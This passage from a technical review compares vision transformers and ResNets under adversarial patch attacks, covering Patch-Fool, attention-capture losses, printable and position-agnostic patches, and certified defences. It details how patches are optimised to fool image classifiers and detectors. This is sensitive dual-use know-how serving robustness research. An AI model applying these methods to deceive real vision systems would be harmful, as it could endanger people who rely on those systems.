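To pick a patch, the attacker runs the clean image through the model and measures how much attention each token receives. Let $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ be the weight that token i gives to token j in head h of layer l. The score of token j in that layer is

$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

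and the attacker takes the patch with the highest score. Fu and colleagues used the fifth layer, because tokens in later layers contain so much information from other patches that they no longer correspond well to one place in the image. A ResNet has no attention weights, so there they picked the patch whose pixels had the largest average gradient, a measure called saliency.

The attacker then changes the pixels of the chosen patch p to raise two quantities at once, the usual classification loss and the attention that p receives:

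$$J = J_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\sum_l J^{(l)}_{\text{ATTN}},\qquad J^{(l)}_{\text{ATTN}}=\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

The weight α is 0.002. The two aims can pull the pixels in opposite directions. Whenever the attention gradient of a layer points against the classification gradient, the attacker subtracts the conflicting part:

$$\nabla J_{\text{ATTN}}^{(l)}-\frac{\langle\nabla J_{\text{CE}},\nabla J_{\text{ATTN}}^{(l)}\rangle}{\|\nabla J_{\text{CE}}\|^2}\,\nabla J_{\text{CE}}$$

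The attack runs for 250 steps and has no limit on how far a pixel may change.

The subtraction has a large effect. In a one-patch attack on DeiT-B, simply adding the two losses left 63.46% accuracy, because the optimisation converged poorly. Combining them with the subtraction left 18.95%, and using the classification loss alone left 22.12%. Testing only the simple sum would have made DeiT-B look quite robust.

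Fu and colleagues tested the official DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 ImageNet images. They also compared ways of picking the patch, using only the classification loss for both families. These are the robust accuracies after an attack on one patch:

| Model | Random patch | Highest saliency | Most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | n/a |
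| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | n/a |
| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | n/a |

DeiT-S was 17.75 points less accurate than ResNet-50 under one unrestricted patch, although the same model was 18.7 points more accurate under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 0.001.

### Was Patch-Fool fair to both families?

DeiT-S was less robust than ResNet-50 even when the attack made no use of attention. With a randomly chosen patch and an ordinary loss, DeiT-S kept 7.41% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 31.57%. This answers most of the objection that ViTs might do worse only because the attack was designed for them and nobody put the same effort into attacking ResNets. Choosing the patch well lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by a further 7.6 points, but DeiT-S's by only 1.2. The attention loss doesn't create the gap either. With the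 full attack, Fu and colleagues report DeiT-S 16.31 points behind ResNet-50, a slightly smaller gap than with a well-chosen patch and the ordinary loss.

The training recipes also differed, since the official ResNet-50's clean accuracy matches the older recipe without strong augmentation. If CutMix helps against white-box patches as it does against textured ones, this difference favoured DeiT-S. Gu and colleagues controlled for the recipe more directly by matching the training, and DeiT-S was still the weaker model.

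DeiT-S would look worse by fooling rate than by robust accuracy because it started from a higher clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 6.25%, a fooling rate of roughly 92%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 24.0%, a fooling rate of roughly 68%.

The strongest objection to this result is that it depends on model size. With the best choice of patch for each family, DeiT-B and ResNet-152 were 0.52 points apart, or 13 of the 2,500 images. The attention loss widened that gap to 3.7 points, and with random patches the gap was 7.3 points. With two patches, DeiT-B kept 1.32% accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 7.41%. Fu and colleagues describe DeiTs as consistently less robust than similar ResNets, but the evidence is thin for one patch at this model size.

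Adversarial training also narrowed the gap between the two smallest models. After training against L∞ changes of up to four grey levels, DeiT-Ti had 22.48% accuracy under a one-patch attack and ResNet-18 had 23.48%. With two patches, ResNet-18 was clearly ahead again, with 11.58% accuracy against 6.25% for DeiT-Ti.

### The ranking flips with density and strength

Fu and colleagues then weakened their attack in two ways. Sparse Patch-Fool limits how many pixels the attacker may change. The attacker learns a score for every pixel and changes only those with the highest scores, while optimising the scores and the new pixel values together. Mild Patch-Fool lets the attacker change every pixel in the patch, but only by a limited amount. Both variants reversed the ranking:

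| Change allowed inside one 16×16 patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | 68.99% | 57.01% |
| About 50 pixels, by any amount | 59.74% | 48.96% |
| About 150 pixels, by any amount | 26.84% | 30.69% |
| About 200 pixels, by any amount | 16.63% | 26.52% |
| All 256 pixels, up to 8 grey levels | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| All 256 pixels, up to 32 grey levels | 45.83% | 35.18% |
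| All 256 pixels, up to 64 grey levels | 30.77% | 29.17% |
| All 256 pixels, up to 128 grey levels | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| All 256 pixels, by any amount | 6.25% | 24.00% |

ResNet-50 lost much of its accuracy to small changes and then levelled off. Removing the limit of 64 grey levels lowered its accuracy by only five more points, but lowered DeiT-S's by more than 24. An L2 limit on the patch produced the same kind of reversal.

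Spreading the changes out had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues let the attacker change 0.5% of the image's pixels, about 250, and varied how many input patches those pixels could lie in. When the pixels had to lie in a single patch, DeiT-S kept 7.89% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.00%. With 16 patches, DeiT-S was slightly ahead, at 1.44% to 1.24%. When the pixels could be anywhere, DeiT-S kept 3.57% and ResNet-50 kept 0.16%.

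The point where the ranking flips depends on which models are compared and how many patches are used. With about 200 changed pixels in one patch, DeiT-B was still ahead of ResNet-152, 32.13% to 25.12%, while DeiT-S had already fallen behind ResNet-50. DeiT-S fell behind ResNet-50 between 64 and 128 grey levels with one patch, but between 16 and 32 with four.

Differences in training are a more serious concern for the light attacks in these tests than for the heavy ones. DeiT-S was less robust than the convolutional network to dense patches despite its stronger augmentation, and it was still less robust when Gu and colleagues matched the training. No such matched test supports its advantage under light changes. The official DeiT-S is much more robust than the official ResNet-50 to small L∞ changes, but in Bai and colleagues' more closely matched comparison the lead was only about 4 points.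 Part of the advantage under sparse and mild patches may therefore come from the training recipe. Gu and colleagues' low-visibility attack is consistent with this explanation, since it did not reverse their ranking.

Joshi and colleagues offer mixed support. Their transformers matched or beat the ResNets when the attack used five blocks smaller than an input patch, but fell behind as the blocks approached 16×16. This matches the effect of density. But when the attacker could change any 256 pixels, DeiT's accuracy fell to 4.65% and ResNet-50's to 13.95%, the reverse of Fu and colleagues' ranking.

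The method of attack probably explains this. Joshi and colleagues chose the pixels from their initial gradients, whereas Fu and colleagues kept revising their choice during the attack. With nearly the same number of pixels, Fu and colleagues cut their ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.16%. The models and images differed, but the gap is so wide that Joshi and colleagues' attack probably missed many successful changes to the ResNet. Joshi and colleagues also found ResNet-50 well ahead of DeiT, by 31.2% to 6.3%, when five patches could change only slightly. That result also conflicts with Mild Patch-Fool, but the two tests are hard to compare because Joshi and colleagues give the limit as eight grey levels in their set-up and as one in their results.

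### Why the three studies disagree

Side by side, the main experiments on DeiT-S and ResNet-50 look like this:

| Study | Attacker's access | Patches | Training | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, first test | output scores | 4 textured, up to 10% of the image | each family's own recipe | 47.7% correct | 19.7% correct |
| Bai and colleagues, all augmentations | output scores | 4 textured, up to 10% of the image | same augmentations, different optimisers | 47.7% correct | 48.6% correct |
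| Gu and colleagues | gradients | 1 on the ViT's grid, 0.5% of the image | same recipe | 61.5% fooled | 30.6% fooled |
| Fu and colleagues, ordinary loss | gradients | 1 on the ViT's grid, 0.5% of the image | official models | 6.25% correct | 24.00% correct |

DeiT-S has a large lead only over a ResNet-50 trained without strong augmentation. When both models were trained with CutMix, they tied against textured patches, and ResNet-50 did much better against a single optimised patch. So the studies don't disagree about which family is more robust under similar training. They don't explain why DeiT-S matches ResNet-50 against four large patches but does worse against one small one.

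Density and strength can't fully explain the results. A textured patch replaces every pixel it covers, often with a very different colour, so if Fu and colleagues' pattern held here, it would hurt DeiT-S more than ResNet-50. But the black-box attacker can only choose among ready-made textures, whereas the white-box attacker adjusts each pixel using the model's gradients. DeiT-S seems especially weak against patches tuned this way, rather than against conspicuous patches in general. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found DeiTs more robust than ResNets to patches with natural corruptions.

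The effects of the attacker's access and the patch area can't be separated in these studies, because both changed together. Testing the missing combinations is difficult. Four white-box patches covering 2% of the image already reduced accuracy to 0.00% for DeiT-S and 1.04% for ResNet-50, so a white-box attack covering 10% would leave both models too close to zero to rank. Gu and colleagues found black-box attacks too weak to be useful when the patch covered 0.5% of the image.

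There is good evidence that small, dense, white-box patches on the ViT's grid fool DeiTs more easily than ResNets of similar accuracy. This evidence includes a comparison with matched training and holds for two pairs of models, but it is weaker at the size of DeiT-B. For larger textured black-box patches, the evidence is one pair of models in one study, where a CNN with suitable augmentation matched DeiT-S. That is enough to reject a general ViT advantage, but not to show that CNNs have an advantage.

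### Reusable patches and newer models

The attacks so far fit a new patch to each image. An attacker who prints a sticker needs a single patch that works on many images, and perhaps on models whose gradients are unavailable. ViTs have often done better in tests of such patches, but the tests don't measure the same weakness.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, attacked ViTs and a CNN with a universal patch, a single pattern optimised over many images. The ViTs resisted it better, even when they had fewer parameters. However, the training recipes differed, so CutMix could account for some or all of this advantage, as it did for Bai and colleagues' first result. A patch optimised for one image and position may also be much less effective elsewhere. When Fu and colleagues moved a patch optimised for the centre of an image, it still worked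 on neighbouring input patches but poorly on distant ones.

Attackers can also use patches made for a different model. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten ready-made patches to 5,000 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-T. The patches were optimised against the CNNs AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, so they had to transfer to another CNN to fool ResNet-50, but to a transformer to fool ViT-B/16 or Swin-T. A patch optimised against ViTs might produce the opposite ranking.

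Kumar and Agarwal also added mild Gaussian noise to the patched images, which lowered accuracy to 19.7% for ResNet-50 and 68.2% for ViT-B/16. They attribute the difference to the architectures, but they don't report accuracy under noise alone. Some of ResNet-50's drop could come from handling noise badly, with or without a patch.

Transfer to ViTs is sometimes stronger. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches from CNN-based models fooled a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k in 40.0% of attempts, and one pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-label set, in 66.4%. They fooled DINOv3, a newer ViT that learns from unlabelled images, in 65.2%. The highest rate among the ViTs was over 99%. Because the rates vary so much, one pretrained ViT is a poor guide to how well patches transfer to ViTs in general.

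*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) is a more recent comparison that includes ConvNeXt. It presents printable patches for aerial photographs and tests them on two segmentation models, which label every part of an image instead of the image as a whole. One model processes the photograph with ConvNeXt-T and the other with Swin-T, and both use the same type of decoder. The attacker has white-box access to both models.

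After the researchers repaired an attack that had failed to converge on Swin-T, its patch succeeded on 5.6% more objects than an unoptimised patch for Swin-T and on 15.2% more for ConvNeXt-T. In the original attack, the loss for Swin-T rose by 8% over 3,000 steps, while the loss for ConvNeXt-T fell by 12%. This failure made Swin-T seem almost immune, because its patch succeeded on 0.5% of objects, no better than an unoptimised one. Each model was less vulnerable to the patch designed for the other model, which succeeded on only 3.2% more objects than the unoptimised patch for Swin-T and 6.0% more for ConvNeXt-T.

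Swin-T still did better after the repair, the reverse of the order for DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under small white-box patches. But these results come from single runs on a different task, with a patch that has to work after printing and across many photographs. Swin also uses attention differently from a plain ViT. The result therefore doesn't overturn the finding for DeiT or show how ConvNeXt and a plain ViT would compare under one small patch.

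## Why are ViTs exposed to patches, and what removes the exposure?

DeiT-S does worse than ResNet-50 against one small white-box patch even when both train with the same recipe, so the architecture probably contributes. The leading explanation is that a single attacked token can capture the attention of all the others. A ViT's ability to weight tokens unevenly also lets a defender make the model leave out tokens that might be under attack.

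### How one token captures attention

An attacker who controls the pixels of one input patch controls the key and value of its token. By changing the pixels, the attacker can raise the dot products between this key and the other tokens' queries. Because the softmax exponentiates these scores, a key that scores moderately higher than the others receives far more attention weight. The other tokens then take in mostly the attacked token's value.

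A small example shows how fast this happens. Take one query and 196 tokens, leaving out the class token. If all the scores are zero, each token gets 1/196 of the weight, or 0.5%. Now the attacker raises one score to s and the other 195 stay at zero. The attacked token's weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{s/T}}{e^{s/T}+195}$$

where T is the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. A standard ViT has T = 1.

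| Score of the attacked token | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 43.2% |

With a score of 8 and no temperature scaling, the other 195 tokens share 6.1% of the attention weight, and each contributes about one-sixteenth as much as before the attack.

The T = 2 column illustrates Smoothed Attention, a defence by Gu and colleagues that sets T above 1 so that no single token can easily dominate. It made DeiT and LeViT more robust to patches and rarely reduced clean accuracy. However, the higher temperature also flattens useful attention, so a helpful token with a score of 3 would drop from 9.3% of the weight to 2.2%. The defence makes capture harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker who can push the score to 16 regains the full 93.9% at T = 2.

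A real ViT is less fragile than a single softmax suggests, because each block adds the attention output to the token's old content instead of replacing it. Each head also has its own weights, so an attacker may capture some heads and miss others. But the final layer uses only the class token, so capturing that token's attention may be enough for the attack to succeed.

A CNN has no attention weights for the attacker to change. Its filters stay fixed after training, and the last pooling step in a ResNet gives all 49 positions of the final feature map equal weight. A patch can still produce extreme values that spread through the layers, but it can't reduce the weight of the rest of the image.

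### What the gradient maps show

To look for attention capture, Gu and colleagues computed the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to every pixel of each attacked image, which measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel. A 16×16 patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-S, about four times its share of the area, and 0.42% in ResNet-50. The most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.17% for ResNet-50. Gradients for the wrong label showed a similar contrast.

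They also used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers into one map of the image. In their examples, the map for an attacked DeiT highlighted the patch, although much of the attention stayed on the object.

These measurements are correlations. A patch that changes the model's answer is likely to have a large gradient whatever its mechanism, and DeiT-S was fooled more often. The most sensitive pixel of DeiT-S was outside the patch in more than 90% of cases, so the capture was usually partial at most.

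Smoothed Attention is better evidence because it changes the suspected cause and the fooling rate falls. But it works by raising the temperature, which changes every attention weight in the network, including those unrelated to the patch.

### Attacking the dot products directly

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) built an attack that targets the suspected weakness. They began with the attacker's gradient, which has two parts because the output of attention is a product of weights and values. One part passes through the weights and the other through the values. In most layers of the ViTs they examined, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. An ordinary gradient attack therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants and mainly changes the content of the attacked token.

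The softmax example shows one reason. At T = 1, the slope of the weight α with respect to its score is α(1−α), which is only 0.005 at the starting weight of 0.5%. Raising the score from 0 to 1 lifts the weight to just 1.4%. An attacker who tries to increase the weight therefore sees almost no progress at first, even though a score of 8 would capture nearly all the attention. Targeting the score directly avoids this flat region.

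Lovisotto and colleagues therefore maximise the scores before the softmax. For head h of layer l, let B be the table of scores and i* the attacked token. Their loss is the average score that the n queries give to that token's key:

$$L^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} B^{hl}_{j\,i^*}$$

The attack combines losses across heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, log Σ exp(L), so it can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to capture. A variant uses only the class token's query. Both are added to the usual classification loss. The attack also rescales queries and keys to an average length of one in every head. Without this step, it failed almost completely, leaving ViT-B at 81.6% accuracy instead of 0.1%.

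They also worked out when one key can attract every query. In a simplified model with random inputs, this became easier with larger projection weights, longer vectors, and inputs whose average was far from zero. An average far from zero separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters, so all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, and moving one key that way raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others.

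Trained ViTs meet these conditions, but the conditions don't predict which ViT is more vulnerable. In the first layer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, a measure of how much they can amplify a change, was 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. It was higher for DeiT-B in all six layers reported, yet DeiT-B resisted the attack better.

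The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a 16×16 patch on the ViT's grid and 250 steps of PGD with momentum, which blends each step's gradient with earlier ones. These are the robust accuracies, with the class-token variant as the attention loss:

| Model | Corner, ordinary loss | Corner, with attention loss | Centre, ordinary loss | Centre, with attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0% | n/a | 31.1% | n/a |
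| ViT-B | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel input | 13.2% | 1.9% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-T | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 16.8% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel input | 41.7% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 45.9% |

Placing the patch in a corner favours the ResNet. Gu and colleagues had also found that patches fooled ResNets most often in the centre of the image, while fooling rates for DeiTs were similar everywhere. The peak remained when they chose images with the object in a corner, so they attribute it to the architecture, in which central pixels affect more of the network's internal values. With the patch in the centre, DeiT-B with 384-pixel input did better than ResNet-50, but the patch covered only a third as much of its image. DeiT-B with the standard input still did much worse than ResNet-50.

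The strength of the optimiser mattered as much as the patch's position. With the patch in the centre, the strongest attack on each model reduced accuracy to 11.7% for DeiT-B and 31.1% for ResNet-50. Testing only with PGD without momentum would have made the transformer look slightly more robust, at 44.2% against 41.5%.

Momentum also lowered accuracy more than the attention loss did. With the patch in the corner, momentum cut DeiT-B's accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%, and the attention loss cut it by another 3.7 points. The attention loss helped the attack most on ViT-B with the larger input. It made little consistent difference in attacks aimed at a specific wrong label.

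Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's attention loss, which uses the weights after the softmax, with their own optimiser and patch position. It left DeiT-B with 52.9% accuracy, making it a weaker attack than the ordinary loss. They present this as confirmation that the softmax hinders the attack. But they don't mention keeping Patch-Fool's step of subtracting conflicting gradients, and Fu and colleagues had also found the attack weak on DeiT-B without that step. The comparison may therefore understate Patch-Fool's strength.

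The transformers also lost far more accuracy than ResNet-50 to a small patch when the attacker had no access to gradients. Patch-RS, a black-box attack that improves a patch by random search, cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.6% to 70.8%, DeiT-B's from 82.0% to 57.3% and ViT-B's from 85.0% to 49.8%. This suggests that DeiT-S kept up with ResNet-50 in Bai and colleagues' black-box test more likely because of the patch area or the use of ready-made textures than because the attack lacked gradients. However, the models differ in size and training, and the patch was again in the corner.

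### Evidence that capture causes the damage

The clearest causal test found that attracting attention to a patch is enough to break DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes a CNN's output. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a patch only to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, without any loss on the detector's predictions. When the CNN was a ResNet-101, a 64×64 patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut the mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, from 54.4 to 2.1.

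They then replaced only the targeted token with the one from the clean image and left everything else under attack. The score recovered to 50.7, so nearly all of the damage had passed through that token. Because the replacement restored both the token's content and its key, this test alone can't separate the two routes.

The same replacement barely helped against a patch made with the ordinary loss, raising the score from 31.8 to 33.4. In DETR, the CNN spreads a patch over several tokens, and the ordinary attack evidently used more than one of them. Attention capture is therefore a proven way to break a transformer, but patches can also break one in other ways.

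Gu and colleagues used the ordinary classification loss, and according to Lovisotto and colleagues, little of that loss's gradient passes through the attention weights. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' explanation, because a small gradient can still add up over the 10,000 steps they allowed, and the share passing through the weights grows in the last layers. But no one has measured how much of DeiT-S's extra vulnerability comes from captured weights and how much from altered content.

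### Models with other kinds of mixing

If attention causes the exposure, models that mix information differently should be less exposed. Gu and colleagues tested several with the same single-patch attack.

MLP-Mixer is the most informative case because it cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but mixes them with weights that stay fixed after training. The attack fooled Mixer-Base on 31.36% of images, close to ResNet-50's rate and about half of DeiT-S's, so cutting an image into patches is not enough to cause the weakness. MLP-Mixer also kept more accuracy than DeiT in Joshi and colleagues' smaller test. The comparison between Mixer-Base and DeiT-S is imperfect because Mixer-Base is larger and averages its tokens at the end instead of relying on a class token.

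LeViT, which places convolutions before attention, fell between the CNNs and the ViTs in vulnerability. This would be expected if attention adds vulnerability, but a hybrid differs from both families in too many ways to tell how much attention adds.

Swin was about as robust as the CNNs, although it uses attention throughout. Gu and colleagues suggest that its windows protect it. An adversarial patch that captures the attention in one window affects 49 tokens, not the whole image, and the windows shift between layers, so the attacked region is grouped with different neighbours. Smoothed Attention hardly improved Swin, which is consistent with there being little capture to prevent. Swin also starts with 4×4 input patches, so a 16×16 adversarial patch covers 16 of its tokens at first. Swin's robustness suggests that the problem is attention over the whole image rather than attention in general,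 but Gu and colleagues did not vary the window size on its own.

### Why the patch grid matters

A ViT's first layer has a separate weight for each of the 768 numbers in an input patch. Optimising an adversarial patch fits its pixels to those weights. Moving the finished patch by one pixel multiplies each number by a weight it wasn't optimised for, but moving it by 16 pixels makes it fill another input patch and produce the same vector, apart from the position embedding.

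Gu and colleagues measured the fooling rate of finished patches after moving them in one direction:

| Shift | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.27% | 0.06% | 2.54% | 0.22% |
| 16 pixels | 8.43% | 0.31% | 29.15% | 0.46% |
| 32 pixels | 4.26% | 0.48% | 18.19% | 0.56% |

A one-pixel shift makes the patch ineffective against both ViTs and CNNs, but only against ViTs does it regain some of its effect at 16 pixels. Gu and colleagues call the shifted patches highly effective, which is fair for DeiT-tiny but overstates the result for DeiT-S, where the fooling rate was 61.5% before the shift. Larger patches of 112×112 pixels kept more of their effect, fooling DeiT-S on about 35% of images after a 16-pixel shift, compared with about 5% after a four-pixel shift.

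An adversarial patch optimised for a random position, usually off the grid, still fooled DeiT-S on 47.9% of images. Off the grid, the patch usually overlaps four input patches. Averaged over all offsets, it covers 56% of the input patch it overlaps most, so the attacker controls several tokens only partly.

Lovisotto and colleagues shrank the adversarial patch within a single input patch, which gives a rough check on what happens when the patch shifts off the token grid. A 12×12 patch, which covers 56% of a token, left DeiT-B at 39.2% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for the full 16×16 patch. The same 12×12 patch left ViT-B at only 6.3%. Even an 8×8 patch, a quarter of one token, reduced ViT-B from 85.0% to 50.1%. Losing control of part of a token weakens the attack, but some ViTs remain very exposed. Moving the camera slightly is therefore a defence against a patch optimised for one exact position,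 but a poor one against an attacker who plans for movement.

### Patches that work at any position

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) trains a small convolutional network to turn random noise into an adversarial patch. (This is not the Shao who led the 2021 comparison of Lp attacks.) Each training step pastes the patch at a random place on an image and uses the ViT's output to update the network, while the ViT's own weights stay fixed. The final patch should make the ViT assign a chosen wrong label to any image, wherever the patch is placed.

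| Patch size | Share of image | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80×80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

These rates measure how often the model predicts the attacker's chosen label. The adversarial patches have 9 to 25 times the area of one input patch, so they cover several whole tokens wherever they are placed.

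Swin was the most vulnerable model here, the opposite of its result in Gu and colleagues' test. Shao attributes this to Swin's greater reliance on low-level features such as edges and textures. Swin's finer grid may also help the attacker, because a randomly placed patch lines up with a 4×4 grid one time in 16, but with a 16×16 grid only one time in 256. Swin's windows protect against a small patch fitted to one image, but not against a large reusable one.

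Shao also printed patches for ViT-B on paper and used a phone to photograph them beside objects, indoors and outdoors. The patches worked in the published examples, including one with a bent print, but Shao gives no success rate for the photographs. The examples show that misalignment doesn't prevent physical attacks on ViTs. The study had no CNN control, so it doesn't show whether a ResNet would have been easier or harder to fool with the same method.

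The 2025 study *Vision Transformers* tested patches that could go on clothing against models that decide whether an image contains a person. During optimisation, the researchers rotated, resized and sheared the patch, changed its brightness and added fabric-like creases. The study describes its results as transfer from CNNs to ViTs, but the training details suggest that it reused the method and optimised a separate patch for each ViT. The success rates of 40% to almost 100% are therefore better read as results of direct attacks on ViTs than as evidence that patches transfer from CNNs.

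Those rates are also hard to interpret because the patches may simply have hidden the person. They covered 30% to 60% of each image, and the images were crops around the person. The researchers left a comparison with random-noise patches to future work. They had no CNN classifier as a control and did not test printed patches. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether ViTs are more exposed than CNNs.

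### Certified defences that leave tokens out

A ViT copes well with missing or damaged parts of an image when no attacker has optimised the damage. When Gu and colleagues put severe but ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur on 96 of the 196 input patches, they fooled DeiT-S on 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 on 18.2%. Certified defences build on this strength by hiding parts of the image from the model, including any part where an attacker may have put a patch, and proving that no patch of a given size can change the answer.

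*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) applies an existing method called derandomised smoothing. The classifier receives one 19-pixel-wide vertical strip of the image at a time, with everything else masked. A 224-pixel-wide image has 224 such strips, because they wrap around the edge. The classifier labels each strip, and the most common label becomes the prediction for the whole image.

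A patch m pixels wide can touch at most Δ = m + b − 1 strips of width b. Suppose the winning label c has n_c votes. In the worst case the patch switches all Δ of these strips from c to the runner-up, which takes Δ votes from one and gives Δ to the other. The answer can't change if

$$n_c > \max_{c'\neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

For a 32×32 patch, about 2% of the image, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the winner must lead by more than 100 votes. An image with 165 votes for the right label and 59 for another has a margin of 106 and gets a certificate. If the split is 160 to 64, the margin is 96 and the image gets no certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a sufficient margin. It holds for any attack that uses one patch of that size.

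The method needs a classifier that can recognise an object from a narrow strip. Salman and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets of similar size under the same smoothing settings. The Wide ResNet-101-2, a ResNet with more channels per layer, is the counterpart of ViT-B:

| Smoothed model | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
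|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |

Even the smaller ViT-S had higher certified accuracy than the Wide ResNet. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where against 4×4 patches ViT-S had 63.8% and ResNet-50 had 59.0%.

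The difference in speed comes from the architecture. Before the first attention layer, a ViT can drop every token that contains only masked pixels, because the position embeddings still encode where the remaining tokens belong. A visible strip 19 pixels wide touches two or three columns of the 14×14 grid, so the model processes 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196. A CNN has to slide its filters over the masked area too. Salman and colleagues found that dropping the tokens barely changed the ViT's accuracy.

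The difference in accuracy is harder to attribute to architecture alone. Without smoothing, ViT-S already outperformed ResNet-50, by 79.9% to 76.1%, and these figures resemble those of DeiT and of a ResNet trained with the older recipe. The certified lead against a 2% patch is much larger, at 13.3 points, but CutMix trains a model on partial objects, and a ResNet trained the same way might close some of the gap.

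Widening the strips to 37 pixels for ViT-B, without retraining, raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and barely changed certified accuracy against a 2% patch, which was 38.2%. Wider strips each show more of the object, but a patch can also touch more of them, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The defended model's clean accuracy is slightly lower than an undefended ResNet-50's, but an undefended ViT-B reaches 81.8%.

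*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) hides a small region instead of showing one. It guarantees only that an attack will be detected, not that the model will recover the right answer. It stops the other tokens from attending to a square block of tokens and makes a prediction for every position of the block. The block must be large enough to cover the adversarial patch wherever it falls on the grid. A 32×32 patch can touch up to 3×3 tokens, and a 3×3 block has 12×12 = 144 positions on a 14×14 grid. PatchCensor accepts the normal prediction if all 144 masked predictions agree with it, and otherwise issues a warning.

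For the proof, suppose a clean image passes the test and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one block hides the patch completely, so the prediction with that block is the same as on the clean image. If the attacked image also passes, all its predictions agree with that one, so its label hasn't changed. The attacker can still cause a warning by making the predictions disagree. The guarantee covers only images whose clean version would pass. If the model misclassifies the clean image when the patch's location is hidden, an attacker might make all the other predictions agree with that wrong answer.

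With a ViT-B, PatchCensor reached 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy against 2% patches was 69.4% in the detailed results but 67.1% in the abstract, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. For comparison, they adapted an earlier CNN defence, Minority Reports, to use the same mask positions with a ResNet-50, and it reached 75.5% clean and 56.3% certified accuracy. The two base models had almost the same accuracy before the defence, but ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters. The ViT also needed no further training, while the ResNet had to be trained to classify images with a square cut out.

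The lead was 29 points on German traffic signs (83.7% to 54.7%), but only 2.8 points on photographs of food and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. PatchCensor's figures aren't comparable with those of Salman and colleagues, because detecting an attack is easier than answering correctly despite it.

Attention helps in both methods because the defender decides in advance which tokens to exclude. An excluded token gets no weight, however high its scores would have been.

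### Recent defences without a guarantee

Certified methods need many predictions per image and still lose a large share of accuracy. Several recent defences aim for higher accuracy by finding and weakening the patch, but without proof that every attack will fail. Their value depends on how well they withstand adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. An existing patch that fails against a new defence may succeed once it is re-optimised.

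*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) puts a median filter in front of a smoothed ViT. The filter replaces each pixel with a typical colour from its neighbourhood, which tends to remove sharp, isolated patterns. With four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the image, accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 31.2% for a smoothed ViT without the filter and 18.3% for a smoothed ResNet-50. The paper reports no attack optimised through the filter. Its reported clean accuracy falls from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rises from one to four. Clean images should contain no patches, so it is unclear what the clean accuracy figures measure.

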